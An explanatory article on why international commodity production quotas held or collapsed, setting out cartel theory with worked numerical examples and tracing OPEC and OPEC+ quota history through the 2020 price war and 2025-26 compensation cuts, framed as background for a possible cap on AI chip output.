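# International commodity production quotas: why they held or collapsed, and what they predict for a cap on AI chip production

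## How an output quota works and what can undo it

An output quota is an agreed limit on how much of a good each party may produce or export in a given period. Governments and companies have put such limits on oil, tin, coffee, sugar, diamonds, fish and, in the 1980s, memory chips. They usually want a higher or steadier price, but fishing quotas are meant to help the stock survive. The World Bank's *New shocks, old tools* counts nearly 30 international commodity agreements that governments set up in the twentieth century, excluding those on oil. Most of them collapsed.

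Raw materials suit such agreements because, in the short run, neither supply nor demand responds much to price. In his chapter on commodity agreements in Prakash (2011), *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets*, the economist Christopher Gilbert explains why this is true of crops. Farmers decide on their inputs before they know what the harvest will fetch, and beans may account for so little of the value of a jar of instant coffee that drinkers barely react when beans become more expensive. If buyers cut their purchases by only 2 per cent when the price rises by 10 per cent, a 4 per cent cut in supply raises the price by about 20 per cent and the sellers' revenue by about 15 per cent, and the sellers have less to grow or dig. For the same reason, a small surplus sharply lowers the price and reduces their revenue. A small producer cannot prevent this alone, because if it holds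 back a tenth of its crop, it loses a tenth of its sales and the price hardly moves.

### The tools

A production quota is the most that a member may produce in a period. Negotiators normally calculate it from a baseline, a reference level of past output or capacity, so a quota might be the baseline less 10 per cent. Much of the bargaining is about baselines, because a member with a high enough baseline can accept a cut on paper and go on producing as before.

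An export quota limits only what a member sells abroad. Gilbert's chapter in Prakash explains that governments have found exports of these crops easier to control than production, because production is spread across many small growers whose yields vary, while exports often passed through a single state marketing board. Growers keep producing, however, so a surplus builds up at home and reaches the world market when the controls end.

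A buffer stock works on the price directly. A manager with a fund buys the commodity when the price falls to an agreed floor, stores it, and sells when the price reaches an agreed ceiling. Export quotas and buffer stocks both take a surplus off the market, but Gilbert distinguishes them by who holds the surplus and who pays for it. Under export quotas the producing countries hold it, which gives them a reason to produce less in future. Under a buffer stock the fund holds it, so producers have little reason to change their output. The fund can also run out of money, because commodity prices tend to stay low for long periods and then spike briefly. During a spike the manager can sell only what is in storage, and once that is gone the price can rise above the ceiling.

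Producers can instead hand their whole output to a single joint sales office, which decides how much to release and divides the proceeds. Members then have no customers of their own to offer discounts to, unless they smuggle.

A trade certificate is a document that must accompany each shipment, stating that the goods come from an approved source or fall within a quota. Importing countries in the scheme turn away goods that lack it, so their customs officers do the checking and no inspector has to visit the mine or farm. The certificate does not itself limit production or trade, and its effectiveness depends on importers' willingness to check for it.

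For that reason it matters a good deal whether buyers belong to the agreement. Before the Second World War the members were typically producers only, according to the World Bank, and afterwards exporters and importers negotiated together. The *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*, which governments drew up in 1948 and which never came into force, shows the terms on which importers were ready to take part. Governments could restrict output or trade in a commodity only after a finding that a "burdensome surplus" or widespread unemployment threatened hardship which the market would not cure in time. Importing countries would together have as many votes as exporting ones. No agreement would run for more than five years without renewal. (Agreements solely to conserve an exhaustible resource escaped these rules.)

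Importers that join a quota agreement can help enforce it by refusing shipments above quota, but they also want low prices and can leave the agreement. A group made up only of producers, such as the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, can raise the price without buyers' consent, but it has to catch members who cheat without importers' help.

### Four producers and the temptation to cheat

A small example shows why there are cheats to catch. Four equal producers each have a cost of 20 per unit, and the price depends on what they produce together:

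price = 120 − total output

If they acted as one company, they would produce 50 units, the output that maximizes (price − 20) × output. Each would get a quota of 12.5 units. The price would be 70, which is 50 above the unit cost, so each would earn 12.5 × 50 = 625.

Now one producer considers overproduction, meaning output above its quota. The other three sell 37.5 units in total, so the price will be 82.5 minus the fourth producer's output. Its most profitable output is 31.25 units, two and a half times its quota. The price then falls to 51.25, and the producer earns 31.25 on each of its 31.25 units, or about 977, while the members that keep to their quotas earn about 391 each. Every member has the same incentive to overproduce. If each chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce, they end up making 20 units each, at a price of 40 and a profit of 400 each. Economists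 call this the Cournot outcome, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician who first analysed it.

| Situation | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep the quota | 12.5 | 70 | 625 |
| One cheats | 31.25 (cheat), 12.5 (others) | 51.25 | 977 (cheat), 391 (others) |
| The agreement has broken down | 20 | 40 | 400 |

If the four met only once, the quota would fail, because a member does better by exceeding 12.5 whether the others comply or not. It can hold if they meet again and again, since a cheat then puts later profits at risk. How much those later profits weigh depends on the discount factor, δ: the value today of one unit of profit that arrives one period from now. Suppose that any cheating ends the agreement for good and that everyone goes back to 20 units, a rule that the economist James Friedman analysed in 1971. A loyal member's profits are then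 worth

625 + 625δ + 625δ² + … = 625 / (1 − δ)

and a cheat's are worth

977 + 400δ + 400δ² + … = 977 + 400δ / (1 − δ).

Loyalty pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (977 − 625) / (977 − 400) ≈ 0.61.

The numerator is the 352 a member gains by cheating once. The denominator is that gain plus the 225 the member loses in each later period. If the cheating goes unpunished for two periods, the cheat collects 977 twice before the price collapses. The condition then becomes δ² ≥ 0.61, so δ must be at least 0.78.

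A discount factor of 0.61 corresponds to an interest rate of 64 per cent per period and one of 0.78 to a rate of 28 per cent, and few governments borrow at such rates. But δ also falls when a government doubts that there will be a next period. A government that borrows at 10 per cent and sees a one-in-three chance of losing office within the year has a yearly discount factor of about 0.61 (two thirds divided by 1.1), which is roughly the lower threshold. Adding members raises the threshold because each gets a smaller share of the joint profit. With ten producers instead of four, it rises from 0.61 to 0.75. The threshold also depends on how long the punishment lasts. If the others went back to the quota after one period of low prices, the loss of 225 could never outweigh the gain of 352, and with two such periods δ would have to be at least about 0.85.

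### Detecting a cheat

All this assumes that members find out when one of them cheats. Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats detection as the central problem. It considers sellers who have agreed on a price but may secretly give discounts. Each seller sees little beyond its own sales, so when customers move to a rival, it has to judge whether the rival has cheated or it has just had bad luck. The *Competition Policy International* article *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20 may put it down to chance. If he loses 400 in 1,000, the same rate, he should suspect the die.

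Stigler calculated how much business a cheat can take before its rivals' losses look too large to be chance. With ten sellers and 100 buyers, nine in ten of whom normally stay with their supplier, a secret discounter can gain 5.4 per cent in sales from each rival, or about 50 per cent from all of them, before any one rival has statistical grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals pool their records, the limit drops to about 29 per cent. Discounts are also hard to keep secret when there are many small buyers. If each discount has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered by a rival, a seller who gives discounts to 100 buyers has a 63 per cent chance of being found out.

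His preferred remedy was to fix each seller's share of the market. He thought quotas, backed by inspection of output and a formula for redistributing the gains and losses from departures, were "the ideal method of enforcement" unless inspection is costly or ineffective. In the example of the four producers, suppose the agreement takes all the cheat's profit on its 18.75 units above quota and gives it to the others. The cheat keeps only the profit on 12.5 units at the lower price, about 391, when it would have earned 625 by keeping to its quota. Cheating then earns less than complying even in a single period, so producers don't need to value future profits to comply. But someone has to make the cheat hand over the profit, and no court or police force can compel a state to do so. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* bases its whole account of treaties on this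 point, arguing that they have to be self-enforcing.

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models sellers who all see the same market price but hide their quantities from each other. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) contrast this with Stigler's model, in which sellers see each other's quantities but not each other's prices. Green and Porter's model is closer to the position of countries under a production quota when nobody can check their wells or mines. The price depends on total output and on random swings in demand, which the producers do not observe, so a low price might mean that someone has overproduced or only that buyers wanted less.

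Their producers deal with this by agreeing on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, everyone keeps to the quota. When it falls below, everyone goes over to Cournot output for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does meanwhile, and then returns to the quota. With the profits of the four-producer example, membership is worth

400 / (1 − δ) + 225 / (1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F)

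where F is the chance, in a normal period, that the price falls below the trigger, and the price war lasts T − 1 periods. If F were zero, this would shrink to the 625 / (1 − δ) of a quota that never breaks. A member that overproduces earns more today but pushes the price down and so raises F. The agreement holds when the extra profit from one more unit just equals the extra risk of a price war multiplied by what the war would cost.

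In this model nobody ever cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The producers know that no one has overproduced, but they go through with the war because overproduction would be profitable from then on if they let a low price go unpunished. Green and Porter concluded that a price that collapses, stays low and then recovers does not prove that an agreement has failed, and may be what keeps it going. They thought the model fit the American railways of the 1880s, which ran a freight cartel, fairly well. In an illustration with numbers close to Porter's estimates for that cartel, a price war happens about once a year and lasts ten weeks, so the cartel price holds about four weeks in five. If wars of that frequency were enough to keep the four producers from cheating, they would average 580 each instead of 625.

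A price war hurts loyal members as much as the cheat. Levenstein and Suslow's survey of empirical cartel studies, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found that successful cartels much preferred monitoring to price wars. They used joint sales agencies or had members report regularly to each other or to a third party. The survey also found that cheating only occasionally broke up a cartel, and that new producers and disputes over terms did so more often. This evidence is about companies, and some of it comes from cartels that prosecutors caught, so it may not apply as well to governments. It does fit the arithmetic above, in which four patient producers who can see each other have little trouble keeping to a quota.

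### Five questions for every case

The theory suggests five things to ask about any quota:

1. Who could exceed the quota without the others seeing it?
2. Who could punish a member that did?
3. Who stood outside the agreement?
4. Who paid for the restraint?
5. What happened when demand changed?

The same questions apply to proposals for an international cap on the output of AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models.

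Punishing a cheat requires spare capacity, meaning output that a producer could bring to market quickly but is holding back. In the example, the loyal members must be able to raise output from 12.5 units to 20. Suppose that no one can make more than 15. A cheat then gains only 87.5, but a complete breakdown costs each member only 25 a period, so the quota holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.78, up from 0.61. Tight capacity reduces the gain from cheating, but it weakens the punishment even more. Some agreements have relied on a swing producer, a large member that varies its own output to offset what the others do. Levenstein and Suslow report that economists disagree about whether such a member helps, because it can discipline the smaller members but they may be too small to discipline it.

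A producer that has not joined a quota benefits from the higher price without cutting its own output, and the more it can supply, the less effect the quota can have. This is free riding, which Barrett distinguishes from non-compliance. He notes that states have an exemplary record of complying with the treaties they sign, perhaps because a reputation for breaking them would make later agreements harder to get. But no state has to sign, and he considers free riding the hardest of these problems to fix. Members can partly address it by restricting trade with non-members, so that once enough countries have joined, the rest lose more by staying out than by joining.

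Restraint also costs some members more than others. If one of the four producers has a unit cost of 10 while the rest stay at 20, then with no agreement it would make 28 units, sell them at 38 and earn 784. An equal quota of 12.5 units each raises the price to 70 but lowers its profit to 750, while each of the other three sees its profit rise from 324 to 625. The most efficient producer will therefore want a larger share or a payment from the others. The international commodity agreements had no mechanism for such payments, and Gilbert, writing in Prakash, observes that low-cost producers were often the least committed to controls. Buyers also pay through the higher price, and if there is a buffer stock, someone has to finance it.

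A rise or fall in demand can upset an agreement. Suppose demand is unusually strong this period, so that the price is 140 minus output, and everyone expects demand to return to normal in the next. The best quota rises to 15 units and the gain from cheating goes from 352 to 506, while the later loss is still 225 a period. The threshold for δ rises from 0.61 to 0.69. In an equally large temporary slump it falls to 0.5. This reasoning implies that booms are the dangerous time, the counterintuitive result of a 1986 model that Levenstein and Suslow describe. Later work in the same line restored the older view, that slumps are the danger, for industries where capacity is expensive and often fully used. Low demand also starts the price wars in Green and Porter's model. A lasting change in demand is harder to handle than a temporary one, because the quotas no longer fit the market and the members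 have to bargain over new ones. Many of the price wars in Levenstein and Suslow's survey grew out of such bargaining.

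## OPEC's quotas, 1982 to 2016

Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960, but foreign companies largely decided how much their wells produced until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. Even after that, OPEC did little more than recommend prices, according to *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2017). It first set production quotas for individual countries in March 1982, when demand for its oil was already falling fast.

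OPEC decided by consensus, so any member could block a total or a share it disliked. Outsiders have never been sure how the members divided the total. Dibooglu and AlGudhea note in *All Time Cheaters versus Cheaters in Distress* that production capacity was generally thought to count for a lot, and they cite earlier work arguing that the shares favoured small producers. A baseline tied to capacity gives every member a reason to build capacity, or claim to have it, before the next round of talks. Some members went without a quota for long periods, and Iraq had none after March 1998. OPEC had no penalty for overproduction, so enforcement depended on another member being able and willing to flood the market.

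### Saudi Arabia as swing producer

Saudi Arabia was the member best able to do that, but for the first few years it did the opposite. In 1983 its oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, persuaded most of the group, but not Iran, to lower their prices. According to CAFE's *The Swing Producer*, he won them over by agreeing that Saudi Arabia would officially become the swing producer, supplying whatever demand for OPEC's oil was left after the other members had sold theirs.

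Gately (1986), in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*, calculated that world oil demand fell by about 10 per cent between 1979 and 1983, as consumers adjusted to the price rises of the 1970s. Demand for OPEC's oil fell much further, by nearly 40 per cent between 1979 and 1982, and stayed low, because Mexico, the North Sea countries and many smaller producers outside OPEC were pumping more. Virtually every member produced at least 20 per cent less in 1985 than in 1979, but Libya's output was down by almost half, Kuwait's by almost 60 per cent and Saudi Arabia's by more than 60 per cent. The war between Iran and Iraq separately reduced their output. World Oil's *Boom to bust* gives Saudi output as about 10 million barrels a day at the start of the decade and an average of 3.4 million in 1985, a fall of about two thirds, which is consistent with Gately's percentage.

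The price fell anyway, by nearly 40 per cent after inflation between 1981 and 1985. Saudi Arabia was producing a third as much oil as at the start of the decade and selling it at 60 per cent of the price, so it earned about a fifth as much. OPEC's share of world production fell from around 48 per cent before it began cutting to a low of 29.2 per cent in 1985, as Asker and colleagues report.

In late 1985 Saudi Arabia gave up the role and set out to win back market share. It also switched to netback pricing, under which, according to World Oil, the price of a cargo of crude depended on what the refined products sold for, and the refiner kept a guaranteed margin. The producer now carried the risk of a falling price, so refiners had little reason to limit their purchases. Between August 1985 and mid-1986 OPEC's output rose by about 4 million barrels a day, or 25 per cent. Saudi Arabia supplied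 more than half of the increase, and Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Iraq and Nigeria also raised output significantly. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* says the price fell by 70 per cent, from $32 a barrel to below $10. Gately, writing in 1986, put it at about $12 in the first half of that year, less than half its earlier level in real terms.

The losses were very unequal. Gately found that Saudi revenue declined only slightly, because the extra barrels nearly made up for the lower price. The other members together raised output by less than 2 million barrels a day, from a base of more than 12 million. With the price halved, that implies their revenue fell by at least 40 per cent. OPEC's total revenue in 1983–85 was already less than half that of 1980–81, and it then dropped to only slightly above its level before 1973.

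Asker and colleagues describe the Saudi move as an attempt to discipline members who had defected, while Gately says Saudi Arabia and some of its neighbours decided to increase their market share. Either motive would have led to the same action. Saudi Arabia had so much spare capacity that it lost less from the price war than the members it was punishing. It had also lost revenue during the previous four years of restraint, both to growing outside producers and to OPEC members that cheated. Outside producers were slower to respond to the low price because the wells they had already drilled cost little to run. Non-OPEC production fell every year from 1988 to 1993, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

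Gately did not think OPEC was finished. He argued that even Saudi Arabia would lose revenue at $12 a barrel, so it could be expected to restrict output, alone if necessary. OPEC agreed to cuts in August 1986 and again in December, when it reduced total quotas from 16.8 to 15.8 million barrels a day and aimed for a price of $18. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's deal is 1986 revisited* reports that Brent crude, the North Sea benchmark, rose to $17.50 and that the price held despite more claims of cheating.

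Saudi Arabia did not go back to adjusting its output to offset whatever the others produced. Dibooglu and AlGudhea compared each member's monthly output with its quota from January 1986 to March 2004 and found no statistically significant relationship between Saudi overproduction and overproduction by the rest. When the others exceeded their quotas by typical amounts, Saudi Arabia neither cut its output to compensate nor raised it to retaliate. It retaliated only when their overproduction was unusually large.

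OPEC's later record was mixed. In November 1997 it raised output just as the Asian financial crisis was about to weaken demand, and the price of oil fell to about $10 a barrel. A joint cut in March 1999, with help from Russia, Norway and Oman, raised the price again. In 2000 OPEC announced a target range for the price, with quotas to change automatically if the price left it. It suspended the range in January 2005 because rising demand had made it unsustainable. In July 2008 oil briefly cost more than $140. After American shale oil production expanded, the price collapsed again, from $108 to under $30 by February 2016. At the end of that year OPEC made a new agreement with Russia and other non-members.

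### Colgan's four tests

Oil prices rose and fell for many reasons over these years, so they can't show whether the quotas worked. If OPEC has any power, low prices lead it to cut quotas and the cuts raise prices, and these two effects are hard to separate. The political scientist Jeff Colgan therefore looked only at output. In a 2014 article in *International Organization*, he used four tests to examine whether members produced less than they would have without OPEC.

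The first compared each country's output in the five years before it joined with the five years after. Colgan set each country's output to 100 in the year it joined, then averaged across countries. If OPEC restrained its members, growth should have slowed after they joined, but it continued at almost the same rate. This has little bearing on quotas, however, because all but Angola of the nine countries that joined between 1961 and 2014 did so by 1975, at least seven years before OPEC set any.

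For the second test, Colgan compared monthly output with quotas from 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole overproduced 96 per cent of the time, and all but two of its members did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The nine main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10 per cent, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's output in 2009. When a member did stay within its quota, it was often because of a strike or an accident.

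Dibooglu and AlGudhea found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas by a much lower average, 3.4 per cent. They used OPEC's production statistics and stopped in 2004, while Colgan used American government data and included the following five years, which may explain part of the difference. Their averages for single members range from 17.6 per cent above quota for the UAE to 1.7 per cent below it for Indonesia. The size of the overproduction is therefore uncertain, but both studies found that OPEC normally exceeded its quotas.

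Members might still have produced less than they would have without quotas, and OPEC might have set the quotas low because it expected cheating. Colgan's third test therefore measured whether output moved when quotas did. Across the nine main members, changes in quotas explained at most 1.8 per cent of the variation in monthly changes in output. The relationship was statistically significant only in Libya and Algeria. The test could miss an effect, however, because a member may adjust its output some months before or after its quota changes. OPEC might also limit output by encouraging members to build less capacity.

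Colgan reasoned that if either were true, members should extract their oil more slowly than comparable non-members over the long run. In his fourth test, he measured the depletion rate (yearly production divided by proven reserves) of 42 oil-producing states over the thirty years from 1980. OPEC members did deplete their reserves more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for world economic growth, oil reserves per head, investment risk, the type of political regime, wars and sanctions. States with large reserves per head had less need to pump quickly, and states with a poor investment climate found it harder to do so. With these controls, the estimated effect of membership was only 0.76 times its standard error, below the ratio of about two that researchers normally look for. Adding membership to the model raised the share of variation it explained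 from 37.3 to 37.6 per cent.

Saudi Arabia's estimated effect was more than twice that of the other members, but it narrowly missed the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Colgan thought the country probably had some market power, but independently of OPEC. He concluded that OPEC was mostly a political club whose reputation as a cartel brought its members prestige, and showed that joining was associated with having more foreign embassies.

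### Levi's objections

In *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, the energy analyst Michael Levi thought the evidence should make people less sure of OPEC's power but that Colgan had gone too far. He pointed out that a country might join OPEC because its oil industry was about to grow rapidly, in which case steady growth after joining could be a sign of restraint. He found the third test more persuasive than the second. On the fourth, he questioned whether investment risk was independent of OPEC. A government that has decided to underinvest in oil is under less pressure to attract investors, so controlling for investment risk could hide part of OPEC's effect.

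Levi also objected to treating a statistically insignificant effect as no effect. On his reading, Colgan's results gave 75 per cent confidence that membership mattered, and a policymaker would be unwise to ignore that because it fell short of 90 per cent. But this figure counts the chance of error in only one direction, so 50 per cent would mean complete ignorance, as Levi himself warned. The more usual two-sided figure would be about 55 per cent. The fourth test neither establishes an effect nor rules one out.

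The size of the possible effect matters more. Colgan estimated that, if the shortfall in his data was real, OPEC's members other than Saudi Arabia were producing 6.6 per cent less than expected. In 2009 that came to 1.6 million barrels a day, or 2 per cent of the world market. In his reply to Levi in *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan argued that this would raise the price by a few percentage points at most in the long run. But buyers respond much less to price in the short run. At the demand elasticity of −0.16 that the economist Charlotte De Cannière estimated from yearly data, taking 2 per cent off the market would raise the price by about 12 per cent if no one else made up the loss. Levi was therefore right that the amount isn't trivial, at least for a few years.

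Colgan also doubted that most members were trying to underinvest, since leaders in Nigeria, Ecuador, Venezuela and Iraq kept saying they wanted to produce more. He allowed that the Gulf monarchies might be different, but said his model accounted for that. Levi answered that the common belief was that a core of members held back, and that members outside the core pumping all they could was not evidence against it.

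### What the oil fields show

Asker and colleagues measured that restraint more directly, using data on individual fields from 1970 to 2014. They prove that in their model of a competitive market, producers exhaust the cheapest oil first, and they compare this result with actual production. Oil from Ghawar in Saudi Arabia, the largest field in the world, cost about $3 a barrel to produce, against $12 for Norwegian offshore oil and $24 for shale oil from the Bakken in North Dakota. But in 2014 Saudi Arabia was depleting its active fields, which held 17 per cent of the world's recoverable reserves, at close to half the rate of the average field outside OPEC. They estimate that OPEC's market power added between $105 billion and $163 billion to the cost of producing the world's oil over the period. They also found that Venezuela and Nigeria were producing oil at much higher cost than Saudi Arabia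 and Kuwait. A cartel that maximized its joint profit would have left the expensive oil for later, so even on this evidence OPEC was dividing output badly among its members.

The 2017 calculation kept world output at its actual level each year, but *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) let it change. The paper used the costs of 21,388 fields and an estimate of demand to estimate how much oil competitive producers would have sold and the resulting emissions. Market power lowered emissions by reducing consumption, but raised them by shifting production to costlier fields, whose oil tends to cause more emissions per barrel. The first effect was far larger, because more than 80 per cent of the emissions come from burning the fuel. On balance, market power prevented 67.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1970 and 2021, about four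 years of emissions from oil at the 2021 rate. By a simpler calculation for 2012 alone, competitive producers would have supplied 32 billion barrels that year instead of 29 billion, or about 8 million more barrels a day.

The quotas can't be credited with all of this, because the period begins twelve years before OPEC introduced them. Asker and colleagues also say that their competitive benchmark captures other distortions, such as taxes, subsidies and political considerations. Market power also delays emissions more than it prevents them, because most of the oil can still be sold later.

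De Cannière (2025), in *Pump it?*, modelled the cartel itself, using 20,569 fields and the years 1990 to 2019. Her main version counts only seven core members (Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the UAE, Qatar, Iran, Algeria and Libya), which hold 80 per cent of the reserves of all the countries that belonged to OPEC in those years. A producer who sells one more barrel lowers the price of all the others, and the model measures how much of that loss the group takes into account. Leaving aside the value of saving oil for later, the group produces up to the point where

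price − θ × (fall in price from one more unit) × (group's output) = unit cost

If θ is 1, the group acts like a single company, and if θ is 0, it ignores its effect on the price. De Cannière's best estimate was 0.17. When she let θ vary with demand, it rose from about 0.16 in the early 1990s to 0.22 at the end of the period, and was higher when demand was strong. This goes against the theory that cartels are more likely to break down in booms, although demand grew over these years, so the rise may reflect other changes.

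She reads 0.17 as a cartel achieving roughly a fifth of its potential. But a group can have a θ well above zero without any agreement. In the example of the four producers, one more unit lowers the price by 1. With the quota in force, the price is 70, output is 50 and unit cost is 20, so θ is 1. After the agreement breaks down, the price is 40 and output is 80, so θ is 0.25. Each producer still holds back a little, because producing more would lower the price of its own units. With six equal producers acting independently, θ would be 0.17, and with seven it would be 0.14. If one producer is much larger than the rest, as Saudi Arabia is, θ is higher than it would be among equal producers. An estimate of 0.17 is therefore no more than one would expect from a handful of large producers acting independently.

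This removes most of the apparent conflict with Colgan. In his fourth test, he examined whether OPEC members depleted their oil more slowly than their reserves per head would predict. The Gulf states have exceptionally large reserves per head, so if they were holding back oil to support the price, his model would attribute much of that to their reserves. The field data pick up the same restraint but don't show whether OPEC caused it. Asker and colleagues state that their method does not depend on whether OPEC is a cartel or a political vehicle for Saudi Arabia and other Gulf countries. The quotas could therefore have done little to restrain most members even while a few Gulf producers kept a large amount of cheap oil off the market.

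It is still disputed whether those few would have held back as much without OPEC. The joint cuts of 1986 and 1999 suggest that OPEC's meetings sometimes helped, since a large producer has more reason to cut when others promise to cut too. But the experience of 1982 to 1985 suggests that such promises had little effect unless Saudi Arabia was willing to cut its own output to offset other members' overproduction, and it stopped doing so after losing two thirds of its output.

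## OPEC+: cuts with Russia, the 2020 price war and the UAE's exit

By 2016 OPEC could no longer expect much from cutting output without other producers. Those producers had added 1.5 million barrels a day in 2015, according to MPR News' *OPEC agrees to first cut in oil production since 2008* (2016). On 30 November 2016, OPEC's members agreed to cut only 1.2 million barrels a day.

Russia was the most important producer outside OPEC. It pumped about as much as Saudi Arabia, and outside the agreement it could benefit from OPEC's cuts without making any itself. Bringing it in also spread a cut over more output. OPEC and the producers, led by Russia, that have coordinated output with it since late 2016 are usually called OPEC+. Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026) reports American government estimates that OPEC produced 35 per cent of the world's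 crude oil in 2025 and OPEC+ about 46 per cent. To reduce world supply by 1 per cent, OPEC alone would have to cut its output by 2.9 per cent, and OPEC+ by 2.2 per cent.

On 10 December 2016 eleven countries outside OPEC promised to cut a combined 558,000 barrels a day. Russia took 300,000 of this, according to S&P Global Platts' *OPEC Output Slumps in December* (2017). The agreement, published as OPEC's *Declaration of Cooperation* (2018), binds them to very little. The non-members undertook to adjust their output "voluntarily or through managed decline", so a country could count output it was already losing from old fields towards its share. The first term was six months, and the parties have kept extending and rewriting the terms. They pledge full conformity with the agreed cuts, and a committee of ministers reviews their output and reports to the rest. The text contains no penalty for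 overproduction and cites each nation's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources. The only real sanction was to flood the market, as Saudi Arabia had done in 1986.

### The price war of 2020

Saudi Arabia used it again in March 2020. Finley, Krane and Medlock (2020) describe the lead-up in *Price War and Pandemic*. Before the ministers met in Vienna, OPEC+ was already holding back about 1.7 million barrels a day. Most analysts had forecast that demand would grow by about 1 million barrels a day that year, and they expected the new coronavirus only to reduce that growth. Saudi Arabia proposed cutting a further 1.5 million barrels a day. OPEC would cut 1 million, including 400,000 from Saudi Arabia, which was already producing 450,000 below its quota. Russia and the other non-OPEC producers in the group would cut the remaining 500,000.

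Russia wanted to keep the existing cuts until the outlook was clearer. Its officials resented American sanctions and worried about the growing market share of American producers, who had added 4.4 million barrels a day of shale oil since July 2016. Saudi Arabia got OPEC to adopt the proposal anyway and presented it to Russia as a final offer. On 6 March Russia refused, and its energy minister, Alexander Novak, said the existing cuts would lapse on 1 April.

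Saudi Arabia then announced that it would produce a record 12.3 million barrels a day from April, up from 9.7 million in February. Russia and the UAE began adding supply too. By 30 March oil had fallen to $20 a barrel, its lowest price since 2002 and about a third of its January level.

The pandemic caused most of the fall. Saudi Arabia and Russia together had promised an extra 3 to 3.5 million barrels a day, while lockdowns were cutting demand by 20 million or more. The extra Saudi production began only after the price had fallen to $20, though traders knew it was coming.

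The war lasted five weeks. On 12 April OPEC+ agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day in May and June, about a tenth of world output, then 7.7 million for the rest of 2020 and 5.8 million until April 2022. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *OPEC+ agrees massive deal to cut oil output* (2020) gives the baselines as October 2018 output for most members and 11 million barrels a day for both Saudi Arabia and Russia. These two countries each agreed to cut 2.5 million, to 8.5 million. The high baseline made the Saudi cut look larger than it was, because 8.5 million was only 1.2 million below Saudi output in February.

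### Why the parties came back

Saudi Arabia was losing a great deal of money because, unlike in 1986, extra sales came nowhere near making up for the lower price. The kingdom could raise output by only 27 per cent, and with the price down by two thirds, its oil would earn little more than 40 per cent of what it had at the start of the year. The government had begun to cut its spending, and Finley and colleagues thought that managing output again would bring in more revenue.

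Storage limited how long the price war could last. Once tanks are full, producers have to shut wells whether or not they have an agreement, so part of the April cut was output that members would have lost anyway. The prospect of full storage put pressure on producers during the negotiations, though the worst shortage of space came after the deal. GEO ExPro's *Oil Crisis 2020* (2020) explains that the American futures price fell below zero on 20 April because the tanks at Cushing, Oklahoma, where sellers deliver the oil, had no room left.

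The United States put unusually direct pressure on Saudi Arabia. Dawn's *Cut oil supply or lose US military support, Trump told Saudis* (2020), a Reuters investigation based on four unnamed sources, reports that President Trump telephoned the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, on 2 April and told him that unless OPEC cut output, he would be unable to stop Congress from withdrawing American troops from the kingdom. Two Republican senators had already introduced a bill to withdraw them. When Reuters asked Trump whether he had made the threat, he answered, "I didn't have to tell him." A Saudi official said the agreement reflected the will of all 23 participating countries.

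The threat helps explain the timing, since Saudi Arabia and Russia confirmed after the call that they were negotiating again. It explains less about Russia, which had no American protection to lose, although Trump also threatened tariffs on oil from both countries. Russia had refused to share a cut of 500,000 barrels a day in March but accepted a cut of 2.5 million for itself in April. The biggest change for Russia between those decisions was the oil price. Importers also wanted the price war to end. Mammadov (2020), in *Saudi-Russia oil price war*, notes that Germany and Japan backed the deal, whereas earlier agreements of this kind had involved only producers.

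The price war appears to have worked as a punishment, because Russia came back within five weeks and accepted a far larger cut. But the pandemic would have brought low prices and full storage tanks anyway, so the episode is weak evidence that Saudi Arabia can discipline a partner of its own size.

### Compensation cuts

A price war is a costly response to a member that exceeds its quota by a few per cent. OPEC+ also uses a milder one, the compensation cut. For example, a member that has produced 100,000 barrels a day above its quota for three months promises to produce 100,000 barrels a day below it for three later months. OPEC publishes the schedule.

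If members kept these promises promptly, they would gain almost nothing by cheating. In the four-producer example, a member that exceeds its quota by *x* units gains 37.5*x* − *x*² in that period. If it produces *x* units below its quota in the next period, it loses 37.5*x* + *x*², multiplied by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the most it can gain overall is about 2, by overproducing by one unit. Without the later cut, it could gain 352. The promises therefore deter cheating only if members make the later cuts, which nobody can force them to do.

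Iraq and Kazakhstan had largely failed to make the compensation cuts they promised earlier, according to Argus Media's *Opec overproducers outline new compensation plans* (2025). It reports that members' monthly overproduction between January 2024 and February 2025 added up to 4.2 million barrels a day, an average of 300,000 over the fourteen months. Iraq cut its output by 160,000 barrels a day in 2024, to 4.13 million, but this was still above its target of 4 million (Argus Media, 2025). Kazakhstan planned to pump about 1.77 million barrels a day in May 2025. Energy Connects' *Pragmatic recalibration* reports that this was 400,000 more than its quota allowed after subtracting the compensation it owed.

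Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans* (2025) lists the new compensation schedules that four members filed in late 2025. The total includes small amounts for the UAE and Oman.

| Promised cut (thousand barrels a day) | Kazakhstan | Iraq | All four members |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 83 | 125 | 221 |
| December 2025 | 131 | 125 | 272 |
| January 2026 | 259 | 125 | 400 |
| February 2026 | 508 | 125 | 662 |
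| March 2026 | 569 | 120 | 720 |
| April 2026 | 569 | 120 | 747 |
| May 2026 | 569 | 104 | 735 |
| June 2026 | 669 | 103 | 832 |
| Sum of the monthly figures | 3,357 | 947 | 4,589 |

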